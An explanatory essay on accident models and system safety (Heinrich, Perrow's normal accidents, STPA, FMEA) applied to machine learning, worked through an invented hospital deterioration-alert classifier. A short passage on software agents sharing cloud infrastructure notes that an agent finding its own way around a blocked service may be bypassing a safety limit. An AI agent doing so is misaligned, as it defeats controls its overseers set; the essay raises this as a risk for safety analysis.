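# Accident and failure models for machine-learning systems in use

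## What an accident model is and why machine learning strains it

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Engineers use one to look for dangers in a design, and investigators use one to trace an accident back to its causes. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes*, from a 2016 course on system safety, people who work on safety use an accident model, though they may not be aware of it.

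Accident modelling developed around factories, aircraft and chemical plants. Engineers now also apply it to systems that contain machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical function to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. How well the older models apply to these systems is still disputed, and the dispute depends on a few terms that have exact meanings in safety engineering.

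### Losses, hazards and accidents

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned have agreed to prevent, such as death, injury, the wrongful denial of a benefit or a breach of someone's systems. In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) count any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable as a loss. An accident is an unplanned event that results in a loss.

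A hazard is a system state that precedes a loss and, in bad enough surrounding conditions, leads to one. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas, the wind may carry it over empty fields, where it harms nobody, or into a town. Engineers direct their work at hazards rather than losses because they can control the release but not the wind.

A component failure is a narrower event, in which a part does not do what its specification requires. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes could not stop the car in the distance left, but they did not fail, because they worked as designed. Whether a part has failed therefore depends on what it was required to do and under what assumed conditions.

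A sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and govern it. For example, an infusion pump is one device in a sociotechnical system that also includes the nurses, the pharmacy and the hospital's purchasing rules. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, stress that the interactions between these elements do most to define such a system.

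### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows that these are different properties.

The lander's software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. The sensors also produced some false signals when the legs swung out during the descent, which was normal for that hardware. The software treated these signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The lander crashed even though the legs and the software both met their specifications. The requirements did not mention the false signals. Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software was not supposed to be running when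 the legs swung out, but the engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

Conversely, a system can be unreliable but safe. If a railway signal turns red whenever its circuit breaks, poor wiring might stop trains every week, but these failures don't cause collisions. People can be unreliable and safe as well. Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring the procedure, whereas at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators helped cause the accident by following their instructions.

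She concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. This conclusion may depend partly on how failure is defined. The lander's requirements were incomplete, and if that counts as a failure, then a failure caused the accident. But by that definition nearly every accident involves a failure, and the advice to make parts more reliable gives engineers no useful guidance. The lander would have crashed even with sturdier legs and cleaner code. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger tank ruptures less often, but when it does, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

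### What an accident model decides

*What is Your Accident Model?* states that "where you look for causes depends on how you believe accidents happen." "What You Look For Is What You Find" is a blunter version published by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body.

The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how much room an analyst has to choose among explanations. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon named Rozo, then typed the letter R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Nobody disputes those events, but Leveson lists seven explanations for the link between them. The pilot did not check the effect of his entry, and the crew skipped the usual cross-check. The paper chart marked Rozo with an R, although the computer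 did not. The display did not show that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest one. The airline had not trained its pilots on duplicate identifiers, the supplier of the charts and the database had not told airlines how the two differed, and no worldwide standard for such databases existed. As far as anyone can tell, all seven explanations are true, and each points to a different repair. An analyst who believes that accidents come from human error will find the first two and may well look no further.

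An accident model also determines where the search for causes ends. Any chain of causes could go back further, so every investigation has a stopping rule, usually an unspoken one. Investigators stop at an event that looks familiar, a departure from some standard, or the first thing that somebody could correct. Sometimes they stop because the information runs out or because the next cause back would embarrass the organisation. After a friendly-fire shootdown of a US Army helicopter over Iraq in 1994, the official report stopped at the fact that the helicopter's pilots had not switched to the required radio frequency. An independent account went one step further back and found that their commander had exempted the helicopters from that rule.

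After an accident, people repair the cause at which they stopped looking. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed and damaged the control cables that ran through it. The pilot landed safely only because he had taught himself to steer with the engines. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and devised a fix to stop handlers from forcing it shut. In March 1974, the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris in the same way, and 346 people died. The American regulator ordered changes to the design only after this second accident.

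Leveson tells this story as a lesson about accident models, but the model was only part of the problem. Government investigators and a subcontractor's engineers had recommended design changes after Windsor, so McDonnell Douglas already had a better explanation. The chain-of-events view gave it a respectable reason to fix whichever link was cheapest. A richer model would have made that choice harder to defend, but the company could still have made it.

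### From dominoes to control

*Dominoes, safety by technique*, a chapter on the history of the field, dates the first published accident models to the 1930s and 1940s. The decisive one came from Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the engineering and inspection division of Travelers Insurance. For his book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Examining the foundation*. He described an injury as the end of a fixed sequence of five factors, which he pictured as a row of dominoes in which removing one keeps the later ones from falling. Ancestry and social environment come first and produce a fault in a person, such as carelessness. The fault leads to an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, which leads to the accident, which leads to the injury.

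That idea is practical for a factory manager because it implies that one well-placed guard or rule can be enough. The model's weakness is that two of the five dominoes concern the worker's origins and character, and none concerns the design of the plant as a whole or the decisions of its managers. Safety and Health Magazine reports continuing doubts about Heinrich's data and conclusions. One ground for doubt is that most of his cases came from plant managers, who had little reason to trace a cause past the worker to themselves.

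Later models relaxed and then abandoned the domino model's fixed sequence of events. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are normal in systems whose parts affect one another in hidden ways and leave no time to intervene. The psychologist James Reason pictured defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up. Jens Rasmussen described how cost and workload pressures gradually move everyday work toward unsafe practice. Nancy Leveson's model, STAMP, treats an accident as a loss of control over the conditions that keep a system safe. Erik Hollnagel's method, FRAM, traces how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to produce an unwanted result. All of these remain in use, including the domino model.

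### A hospital alert, from end to end

The methods are easier to compare when applied to the same system. The hospital described below and all its numbers are invented.

The hospital uses a classifier, a learned model that sorts its inputs into classes, to spot patients whose condition is getting worse. The classifier takes in each patient's vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and temperature) and computes a risk score. If the score passes a threshold, an alert goes to a nurse's handset. The nurse checks the patient and may call a response team or decide that nothing is wrong. An outside vendor built the classifier and retrains it each quarter.

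The vendor determined much of the system's behaviour before training, when it chose the problem. Medical records have no entry for "getting worse", so the vendor used transfer to intensive care within twelve hours as a stand-in. But transfers also depend on whether intensive care has a free bed. The vendor then gathered old records from its client hospitals, each labelled with whether a transfer followed. Training adjusted the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels as closely as possible. To evaluate the classifier, the vendor measured its errors on records kept out of training. At deployment, technicians connected the classifier to the ward's monitors and handsets, and somebody set the threshold. Since then the vendor has monitored the numbers of alerts and missed cases, and each quarter it retrains the classifier with new records added to the old.

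Dobbe and Wolters drew up a map of this kind by interviewing people who build and manage models in the financial industry. They divide the lifecycle into experimental, deployment and operations stages. They criticize people who work this way for attending to hardware, software, inputs and outputs while leaving out stakeholders, decision-making, institutions and final outcomes. The evidence is narrow, since the cases all relied on a single outside company for their development practices and the study dates from late 2021 and early 2022. But the hospital would have the same gap, because the vendor's accuracy figures don't cover how many beds the nurse is covering tonight, how managers staff the response team, or who in the hospital may refuse a new version of the classifier.

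The hospital and the vendor together agree on three losses:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting harm from an illness that staff could have treated in time.
- L-2: A patient comes to harm from treatment that the patient did not need.
- L-3: Confidential patient records reach people who have no right to them.

From these follow four hazards, each with the loss that it can lead to:

- H-1: A deteriorating patient goes without treatment for longer than the illness allows (L-1).
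- H-2: Staff treat a patient for a deterioration that the patient does not have (L-2).
- H-3: The response team is busy with patients who do not need it (L-1).
- H-4: Patient records sit where outsiders can read them (L-3).

The list deliberately omits "The classifier misses a patient." Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to describe a state of the whole system without naming any component, because a list of component faults narrows the search from the start. A missed patient is one cause of H-1, and others include a flat handset battery and a nurse who has seen nine false alerts since midnight. "A patient is seriously ill" does not qualify either, because hospitals are meant to have seriously ill patients.

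The list also depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. A vendor working alone might include only the classifier, which would leave H-3 off the list.

### Where machine learning causes trouble

Many of the alert's possible failures are ordinary engineering faults, such as loose sensors and server crashes. The older accident models handle these well but have difficulty with the classifier.

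Nobody wrote down what the classifier should do for every patient. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data as the specification of a learned component. That specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Designers have to assume that an input between two training examples should get an output between their labels. This undermines the notion of a component failure because, as Leveson points out, there can be no failure where nobody has specified or assumed a requirement. If a patient arrives with an implanted heart pump that leaves hardly any pulse, and the training records held no such patient, the classifier may give a low score and the patient may then deteriorate. There is no good answer to whether the classifier failed, because its specification doesn't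 cover the case.

Even where the specification is clear, some errors are expected. Suppose the vendor's contract requires the classifier to catch 85 percent of deteriorating patients and to raise false alerts for at most 5 percent of the others (both figures are invented). On a day with 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are deteriorating, a classifier that exactly meets the contract catches 17 and misses 3. It also raises 49 false alerts among the other 980, so about one in four of the 66 alerts the nurses receive is real. The three missed patients are in danger without an alert, even though every component has met its specification.

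The errors also don't fall at random. The National Academies report notes that learned models tend to do better on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the three missed patients are more likely to be the unusual ones. This matters for any method that multiplies failure probabilities, since it assumes that failures behave like chance events. Leveson and Thomas hold that software does not satisfy this assumption at all. That seems slightly too strong for a classifier, which does have a measurable error rate, though the rate holds only for patients like those in the test.

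Data shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies report describes it as a frequent problem when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and it is then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. The vendor could not avoid the problem by leaving the classifier unchanged, because patients change and new drugs, devices and diseases keep arriving. For such open settings, the report recommends an "outer loop" in which engineers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the model. But retraining can make a hazard analysis out of date. If the vendor replaces the classifier in April, an analysis the hospital finished in January no longer describes the one in use.

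Finally, nobody can read the classifier's reasoning off its code. The program that runs it may be short and clear, but the rule for raising an alert is contained in a large set of numbers produced by training. Code review and tracing requirements through software, both standard checks in safety engineering, may therefore not be enough. The available methods of mathematical proof certify resistance to only a few restricted kinds of tampering with the input, and they do not scale to large networks. That leaves testing, but a system can pass a test for the wrong reason. The National Academies report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. The hospital's classifier could have a similar flaw. Nurses measure a patient more often when they are worried, so if the records show the time of each reading, the classifier may have learned to track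 how worried the nurses were. It would then do well in tests but get worse once the ward automated its measurements.

An investigator who works back from a missed patient to the classifier will find only a score, which makes it hard to trace the causes further. Rasmussen similarly explained that so many investigations end with the operator because it is hard to continue the search through a human being. In the hospital, the search can now stop at either the nurse or the classifier. Engineers can test the classifier by changing inputs that should not matter and checking whether the score changes, but this works best when someone already suspects the right input.

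## Deciding whether a system is simple, complicated or complex

An analyst could study the hospital alert by examining the monitors, classifier, handsets and nurses separately. This works if the parts affect one another in a few known ways, but otherwise it misses accidents that arise from their interactions. People often decide whether to use this approach by calling a system simple, complicated or complex. These terms come from several classifications, each of which sorts something different.

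### Problems, decisions and accident models

*Complicated and Complex Systems* (Glouberman and Zimmerman, 2002), a discussion paper for a Canadian commission on health care, sorts problems into simple, complicated and complex. Its example of a simple problem, quoted in BetterEvaluation's summary of the paper, is cooking from a recipe, which takes no particular expertise because the recipe is already tested. Zimmerman explained the other two classes in a 2010 New York Times article, excerpted in the blog post *Simple Principles that Guide a System*. Sending a rocket to the moon is complicated, because it takes blueprints, mathematics and carefully calibrated hardware. Raising a child is complex, because blueprints and mathematics don't help. She called a hip replacement complicated and running a health care system complex, so one hospital can have problems of both kinds.

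The Cynefin framework, which David Snowden and Mary Boone set out for managers in 2007, sorts the situations that decision-makers face into five classes. In a simple situation, the link between cause and effect is obvious, so the decision-maker recognises the case and applies the usual response. In a complicated one, finding the link takes expertise, so the decision-maker analyses the situation before acting. In a complex one, the link becomes clear only afterwards, so it makes sense to try something small and watch what happens. In a chaotic one, people have to act first to restore some order. The fifth class is for people who can't tell which of the other four they are in.

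Hollnagel sorts accident models into three types. A simple linear model, such as Heinrich's domino model, describes an accident as a chain of events. A complex linear model, such as Reason's Swiss cheese model, adds latent conditions, which are existing weaknesses that do no harm until other events expose them. In a non-linear model, such as the one behind the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), ordinary variations in performance can combine to cause an accident without any part failing.

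These labels mislead when people carry them from one scheme to another. A Cynefin label describes the situation a particular person faces at a particular moment, but *Complexity for complexity* (Ale and Slater, 2023) cites Snowden and Boone when it describes today's engineering systems as complex and occasionally chaotic. Suppose all the hospital's alerts stop at three in the morning. The night manager, who has no idea why, is in a chaotic situation. The vendor's engineer, who can see that a security certificate has expired, is in a simple one, although the system is the same. Glouberman and Zimmerman's three classes are classes of problem, but the word "systems" in their title makes a similar mistake easy. Setting the alert threshold is a complicated problem and getting tired nurses to trust the alerts is a complex one, but neither label describes the whole system.

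Hollnagel's labels also clash with those of Charles Perrow, who uses "complex" as the opposite of "linear", so "complex linear" would be a contradiction in his terms. An analyst who decides that a hospital is complex in Perrow's sense and then picks a complex linear model will end up with the Swiss cheese model, which does not include the feedback loops that made the hospital complex.

### Normal accident theory

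Perrow's own classification sorts systems by how an accident would develop. He worked it out after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where over half of the reactor's core melted. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but the combination produced readings that were correct yet misleading, and the operators' trained responses made matters worse. The whole core could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen what was wrong.

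The first of his two axes is interaction. In a linear system, parts affect one another in a planned and visible order. On an assembly line, for example, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand at the time. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so that trouble in the first stage appears where nobody expects it.

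The second axis is coupling. A tightly coupled system has little slack between steps, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. For example, if part of a dam gives way, nobody can isolate the failure. A university is loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
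| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, single-purpose agencies | Universities, military expeditions |

Perrow then distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component-failure accident, a part fails and the consequences follow in a way that people can understand, even if they can't stop them. In a system accident, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Component-failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow regards them as preventable. System accidents are rare, but he calls them normal because the possibility is built into the system.

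He argues that designers cannot remove this possibility. Anything in a system can fail, including the design, the equipment, the procedures, the operators and the supplies. Designers add safeguards such as alarms and backups, but in an interactively complex system nobody can foresee all the combinations of small failures. Even 100 parts allow 4,950 pairs of failures and 161,700 groups of three. Occasionally, a combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators, and tight coupling lets the failures spread before they work out what is happening.

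Adding safeguards may not make a system safer, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with other parts. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Cook, a physician, observes in the short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* that remedies adopted after an accident usually increase a system's coupling and complexity.

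Perrow also doubts that an organisation can manage a system that is both tightly coupled and interactively complex. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole system, but interactive complexity requires local control, because only operators close to a small failure can make sense of it. He concludes that society should abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident, scale them back, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

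Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They accept Perrow's point that redundancy can backfire, citing his example of the Fermi reactor, but object that he considers no other engineering remedy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove an unnecessary connection or fit an interlock, which blocks an action while it is unsafe. Some of these changes make a system simpler. Engineers also don't need to foresee every cause of an accident. Ships carry lifeboats, for example, although nobody has listed every way a ship could sink.

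The objection is a little unfair, since Perrow does recommend redesign, and Dulac and colleagues' own remedies follow from his two axes. They still disagree about how much performance a safer design must give up. Perrow notes that Canada's more forgiving reactors are reportedly far less efficient than American ones, whereas Dulac and colleagues hold that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Neither side offers enough evidence to settle this in general, so engineers have to consider it for each system.

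### Questions that place a system

A system can be complex in one respect and linear in another, so the analyst should begin with a hazard and a path that leads to it. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, recommend a separate analysis for each "target", meaning each thing that the model's output can affect. The following questions adapt Perrow's lists of traits. For interactions, each "yes" counts toward complex:

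1. Do parts with different jobs depend on one shared thing, such as a server, a data feed or a model?
2. Does anything that the system puts out come back later as an input?
3. Do two or more controllers, human or automatic, act on the same thing?
4. Do operators have to infer the system's state from indicators because they can't see it directly?
5. Would the effects of a fault in one part surprise the people who run the others?

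For coupling, each "no" counts toward tight:

1. Can the process pause, or take its steps in another order?
2. Is there a second way to reach the same goal?
3. Is there slack in staff, supplies or capacity?
4. If something breaks, can people improvise a substitute, beyond the backups that the designers provided?
5. Can somebody notice a fault and correct it before harm occurs?

The last question allows a rough measurement. Williams and Yampolskiy judge the chance of timely intervention by the delay before an output takes effect, what operators can observe, how often they look and how easily they can correct a fault. An analyst can turn these into a comparison of times:

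*slack = time until harm − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)*

If the slack is negative, the path is tightly coupled in practice, whatever the system diagram looks like. For the other questions, there is no agreed number of answers that makes a system complex or tightly coupled. Two people can classify the system separately and then discuss the answers on which they differ, because these often concern parts of the system that one of them doesn't understand.

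### Four cases

The details and numbers in these cases are invented.

A bank collects loan applications during the day, scores them overnight at 2 a.m. and sends out its decisions at noon. This process is linear because data moves in one direction, from the application file to the score to the letter. It is also loosely coupled, because staff can repeat a failed run and have time to catch errors. If a new file format puts applicants' ages in the income column, an employee who checks the refusal rate at 9 a.m. has three hours to stop the letters. The most likely accident in such a system is a component failure.

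Retraining is the one exception. The bank learns who repays only from the people it accepted, so each new version of the model trains on the results of earlier decisions. This feedback loop is complex, but it unfolds over months, which leaves time for a correction if someone is monitoring it.

The hospital alert's monitors and handsets use the same network, so one fault can stop both the readings and the alerts. All wards share one response team. The classifier gives the nurse a score without reasons, although the nurse can still look at the patient. These features put the alert on the complex side.

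The system's coupling depends on the path and the time of day. Suppose an illness allows 60 minutes before lasting harm. On a quiet day, the nurse notices an alert in 5 minutes and takes 15 to reach and examine the patient, and the response team arrives in another 10, which leaves 30 minutes of slack. On a bad night, the same steps take 10, 30 and 35 minutes, so the slack is minus 15. If the classifier misses the patient, nobody may notice until the next routine round, up to four hours away, so on that path the slack can be negative even on a quiet day.

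The path to H-1, a deteriorating patient going without treatment for too long, is therefore complex and tightly coupled. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a patient-safety website's review of Perrow's book, also places hospitals in the complex and tightly coupled cell. The path to H-2, unneeded treatment, is more loosely coupled because the nurse examines the patient before anyone starts treatment.

Each car in a driverless fleet is tightly coupled to the road around it. At 50 kilometres an hour, it covers about 14 metres a second, so a remote operator who needs ten seconds to understand a scene can't help in an emergency. The car's interactions are also complex, because it and other drivers react to each other.

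Coupling between the cars is looser, because a crash in one district doesn't cause another across town. The cars are more tightly coupled through the software, maps and streets they share. A faulty software update or a wrong map can affect all of them at once, and cars that each stop safely may together block a street that an ambulance needs. If the company sends each update to fifty cars first and waits a week before updating the rest, it gains time to catch faults, but the cars gain no extra time for emergency braking.

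**Software agents on shared infrastructure.** Several companies run agents on one cloud service. An agent is a program that uses a learned model to choose actions and carry them out. The agents share storage, network capacity and perhaps the same model, and some read what others write. When a service slows down, agents that retry requests add to the load and slow it further. For this system, nearly every answer on the interaction list is "yes".

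Agents are tightly coupled if they act within seconds and nobody has capped what each can delete, spend or send. Separate credentials, spending caps and queues loosen the coupling. A second route to the same goal usually counts as slack, but an agent that finds its own way around a blocked service may also be bypassing a safety limit.

### One classifier in three cells

Suppose a manager at the hospital runs the same classifier once a month over old records to plan staffing. This use is linear and loosely coupled, because no patient's treatment waits for the results and the manager can check them against other figures.

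Now suppose the hospital lets each alert reserve an intensive-care bed and call the response team without waiting for a nurse. This use is complex and tightly coupled on every path. On the day described earlier, with 1,000 patients, 49 of the classifier's 66 alerts are false. The nurse's examination no longer stops these false alerts, so they take beds from patients who need them. The change also creates a new feedback loop, because the vendor trains the classifier to predict transfers to intensive care and a reserved bed makes a transfer more likely. The alerts would therefore help produce the labels for the next round of training, and false alerts could start to look like correct predictions.

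The classifier's parameters are the same in all three uses, so an analyst who knows only the model cannot tell which cell it belongs in.

### Applying Perrow to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, makes the broadest case that Perrow's theory applies to AI. He argues that AI systems are complex, opaque, fast and tightly coupled, that the people who train and run them have aims besides safety, and that competition makes all this worse. He finds it plausible that many AI applications are even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

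Maas's evidence for complexity is mixed. He cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, but those are component faults, which simple programs have too. Opacity is more relevant, since Perrow's traits of complex systems include indirect information and limited understanding. Still, an opaque model that feeds only a monthly report has little to interact with. Maas also treats common-mode failure as uncertainty about where an error began. In safety engineering, the term means that several parts fail together from a shared cause. He could have made a stronger argument using that meaning, because many organisations may rely on the same model.

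Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, likewise mention the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 as a sign of complexity, but that number measures size. Their comparison of old and new translation software is more useful. Older programs worked in separate steps, each with a result developers could check, while a single network now does the whole job without such checkpoints. This removes some interactions between parts, but also places where a person could have caught an error.

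Maas argues more convincingly that although operators of complex systems learn from near misses, it is unclear what a near miss would look like for some AI applications. If the hospital's classifier misses a patient who then recovers without treatment, the records may contain nothing to investigate.

The two papers disagree about coupling. Maas argues that many AI applications are tightly coupled because they make decisions quickly and are part of large networks. Bianchi and colleagues argue that AI models are not yet tightly coupled, because few systems feed one model's output into another. They submitted their paper in 2022, and it has since become common for models to call other programs and other models.

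A fast algorithm or a chain of models does not by itself make a system tightly coupled. Maas concedes that an algorithm used in criminal sentencing may be fast while the courts that act on it are slow, which leaves time to find errors. Conversely, in a case Bianchi and colleagues describe, children ordered toys through a voice assistant without their parents' knowledge, and the important link was to a credit card. They suggest that a car with a language model should ask the driver to confirm an operation before carrying it out. That pause would help when changing the destination but would be dangerous during emergency braking.

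Maas's remaining steps, about mixed aims and competition, do not show that AI accidents will be system accidents. In Perrow's purest case of a system accident, there is no pressure to produce and nobody does anything seriously wrong. Pressure makes small failures more frequent, which raises the chance of both kinds of accident. Maas expects less trouble in fields such as health care, where everyone involved has an interest in safety. But he also notes that companies may keep incidents quiet for fear of revealing how their systems work, and the hospital's vendor could have the same fear.

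Williams and Yampolskiy turn the theory into a scoring method. They rate coupling and interaction on three levels each and combine them into a risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic. Most usefully, they score each target separately. They rate HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as high risk for its control of life support but low risk for navigation, because a crew plans course changes well in advance.

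The combined score describes how an accident might develop. Williams and Yampolskiy estimate the damage separately, so Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016, can score "catastrophic", a level above HAL's control of the astronauts' air. For a risk of medium or higher, they recommend less complexity and more centralised control around the AI, but this advice doesn't account for their own point that centralisation increases coupling. A hospital that sent every alert through one central desk, for example, would get a clearer picture of its patients but also create a bottleneck.

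### Objections to the theory

The axes are hard to measure. Williams and Yampolskiy admit that the difference between linear and complex is subjective, because a process that baffles a beginner may look linear to an experienced operator. Experts also disagree about familiar systems. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents, cite air traffic control as complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its designers decoupled it by using separate sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. They add that tight coupling produces interactive complexity, so the two axes are not fully independent.

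Perrow would reply that both properties can be measured in a well-defined industry. He cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured them in the petroleum industry and, by his account, supported the theory. None of the three AI papers contains a comparable study. Rough judgements can still be enough to compare two designs for the same system. For example, the hospital can see that automatic bed reservations remove slack without using a universal scale.

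A more serious worry is that people judge coupling after the event, calling a system tightly coupled if it has an accident and loosely coupled if it stays safe. No evidence could then count against the theory. Bianchi and colleagues write that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, and Maas lists the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among the accidents to which others have applied the theory. But Perrow himself says that neither was a system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes.

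Perrow also reports that many people feared computers unable to handle the year 2000 would set off a worldwide chain of failures. Some did fail, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. This test is ambiguous, since programmers had repaired a great many systems beforehand. The best protection is to write down a system's placement, with reasons, before anything happens, and to compare systems that had accidents with similar ones that did not. Perrow complains that investigators rarely make that comparison.

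Finally, an "inevitable" accident may still be unlikely during the years a system is in use. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a remark by Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes." If the chance of an accident in any year is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. With a yearly chance of 1 in 50, the probability of an accident within 30 years is about 45 percent. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, it is 0.3 percent. Both accidents are inevitable in the long run, but only the first should worry someone who plans to run the system for 30 years.

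Wide use makes the remark less reassuring for software. Suppose 5,000 hospitals install the same alert and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year. If the accidents are independent, there is about a 39 percent chance of at least one in a year. Because the hospitals share a model, their accidents are probably not independent, so there may be longer quiet periods and then accidents in several hospitals at once. Bianchi and colleagues propose adding availability to Perrow's axes because so many people can obtain and run AI models, and this arithmetic is a good reason to do so. However, the result depends on the yearly chance of an accident, which neither they nor Perrow can supply.

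### What each cell means for the analysis

Component failures are the more common cause of accidents in every cell, so analyzing individual parts is always worthwhile. For a linear and loosely coupled system, that analysis may be nearly enough. The bank can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part can fail and ranks the consequences, and then add checks on the incoming file and the refusal rate.

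In a linear, tightly coupled system, engineers need to pay more attention to how a failure spreads. A fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, suits such a system because engineers know most of those combinations. Protection must be automatic, since people won't have time to step in.

In a complex but loosely coupled system, nobody can list all the combinations, but people have time to notice and correct them. Hollnagel's FRAM suits such a system because it doesn't depend on a list of failures. Small trials also make sense. The hospital could try a new threshold on one ward and watch what the nurses do, provided it keeps the spare staff who can correct problems.

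If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, the analyst should first ask whether it has to be. For example, having a nurse check each alert before a bed is reserved may improve safety more than any analysis of automatic reservations would. If the design stays, Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits it better than a list of parts that could fail, because STPA covers hazards that commands and feedback can produce even when every component works.

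A complex system doesn't always need the most elaborate model. Ale and Slater warn that the more closely a model resembles the real system, the harder it is to understand, until analysts may need a second, simpler model to explain the first. They also note that ordinary engineering barriers still work in complex systems, though a broken barrier is harder to notice there because nothing may go wrong immediately. A backup alarm for the hospital's network is useful whichever cell the alert is in, but somebody has to test it regularly.

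## Analysing component failures and layers of protection

Analysts who study a system part by part usually begin with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They work forward from the ways each part can fail to the harm that might follow, so they can start without knowing the hazards. In *Planning for Mistakes*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) report that FMEA is widely used in aviation, car making, health care, food services and chip manufacturing.

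### FMEA on the hospital alert

The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, called its failure modes. For each mode, the analyst records the effect on the system, how somebody would notice the failure, and a possible remedy. In the usual version, the analyst also scores each mode from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure happens), and detection (how hard the failure is to notice before it does harm). A detection score of 10 means that almost nobody would notice in time. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000. The team deals with the modes that have the highest numbers first.

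For the hospital alert, six rows might look like this, with invented scores:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Loose oxygen sensor sends a normal-looking value | Score too low (H-1) | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Data feed | Network fault freezes the readings | Score stays the same as the patient gets worse (H-1) | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
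| Model | Low score for a deteriorating patient | No alert (H-1) | 9 | 7 | 8 | 504 |
| Model | High score for a stable patient | Needless check, perhaps needless treatment (H-2, H-3) | 4 | 9 | 2 | 72 |
| Display | Handset battery runs flat | Alert reaches nobody (H-1) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 |
| Response | Team is busy with another patient | Treatment comes late (H-1) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |

Analysts can use the separate scores to find remedies. Frozen readings are rare but hard to notice, so the hospital could have the handset show a warning when a reading is more than ten minutes old. That might cut the detection score from 8 to 2 and the risk priority number from 144 to 36.

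To find failure modes that nobody has thought of, Kaestner and Vasilescu suggest borrowing from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "less" and "late", to what each component should do. For learned components, the slides add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". Applying "late" to the classifier reveals a failure mode missing from the table, in which the score passes the threshold only after the nurse could have seen the illness for herself. "Incomplete" reveals another, in which the classifier computes a score although the blood pressure reading is missing.

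FMEA considers each failure separately. The table lists a false alert as a minor nuisance and a busy response team as a separate problem, but 49 false alerts a day may be keeping the team busy. The table doesn't show that link, so an analyst has to notice it.

### Why the product of three scores can mislead

Two rows in the table have a risk priority number of 72. One is a false alert, which usually takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, and the other is a busy response team, which can lead to a patient's death. They tie because the false alert's high occurrence score makes up for its low severity score.

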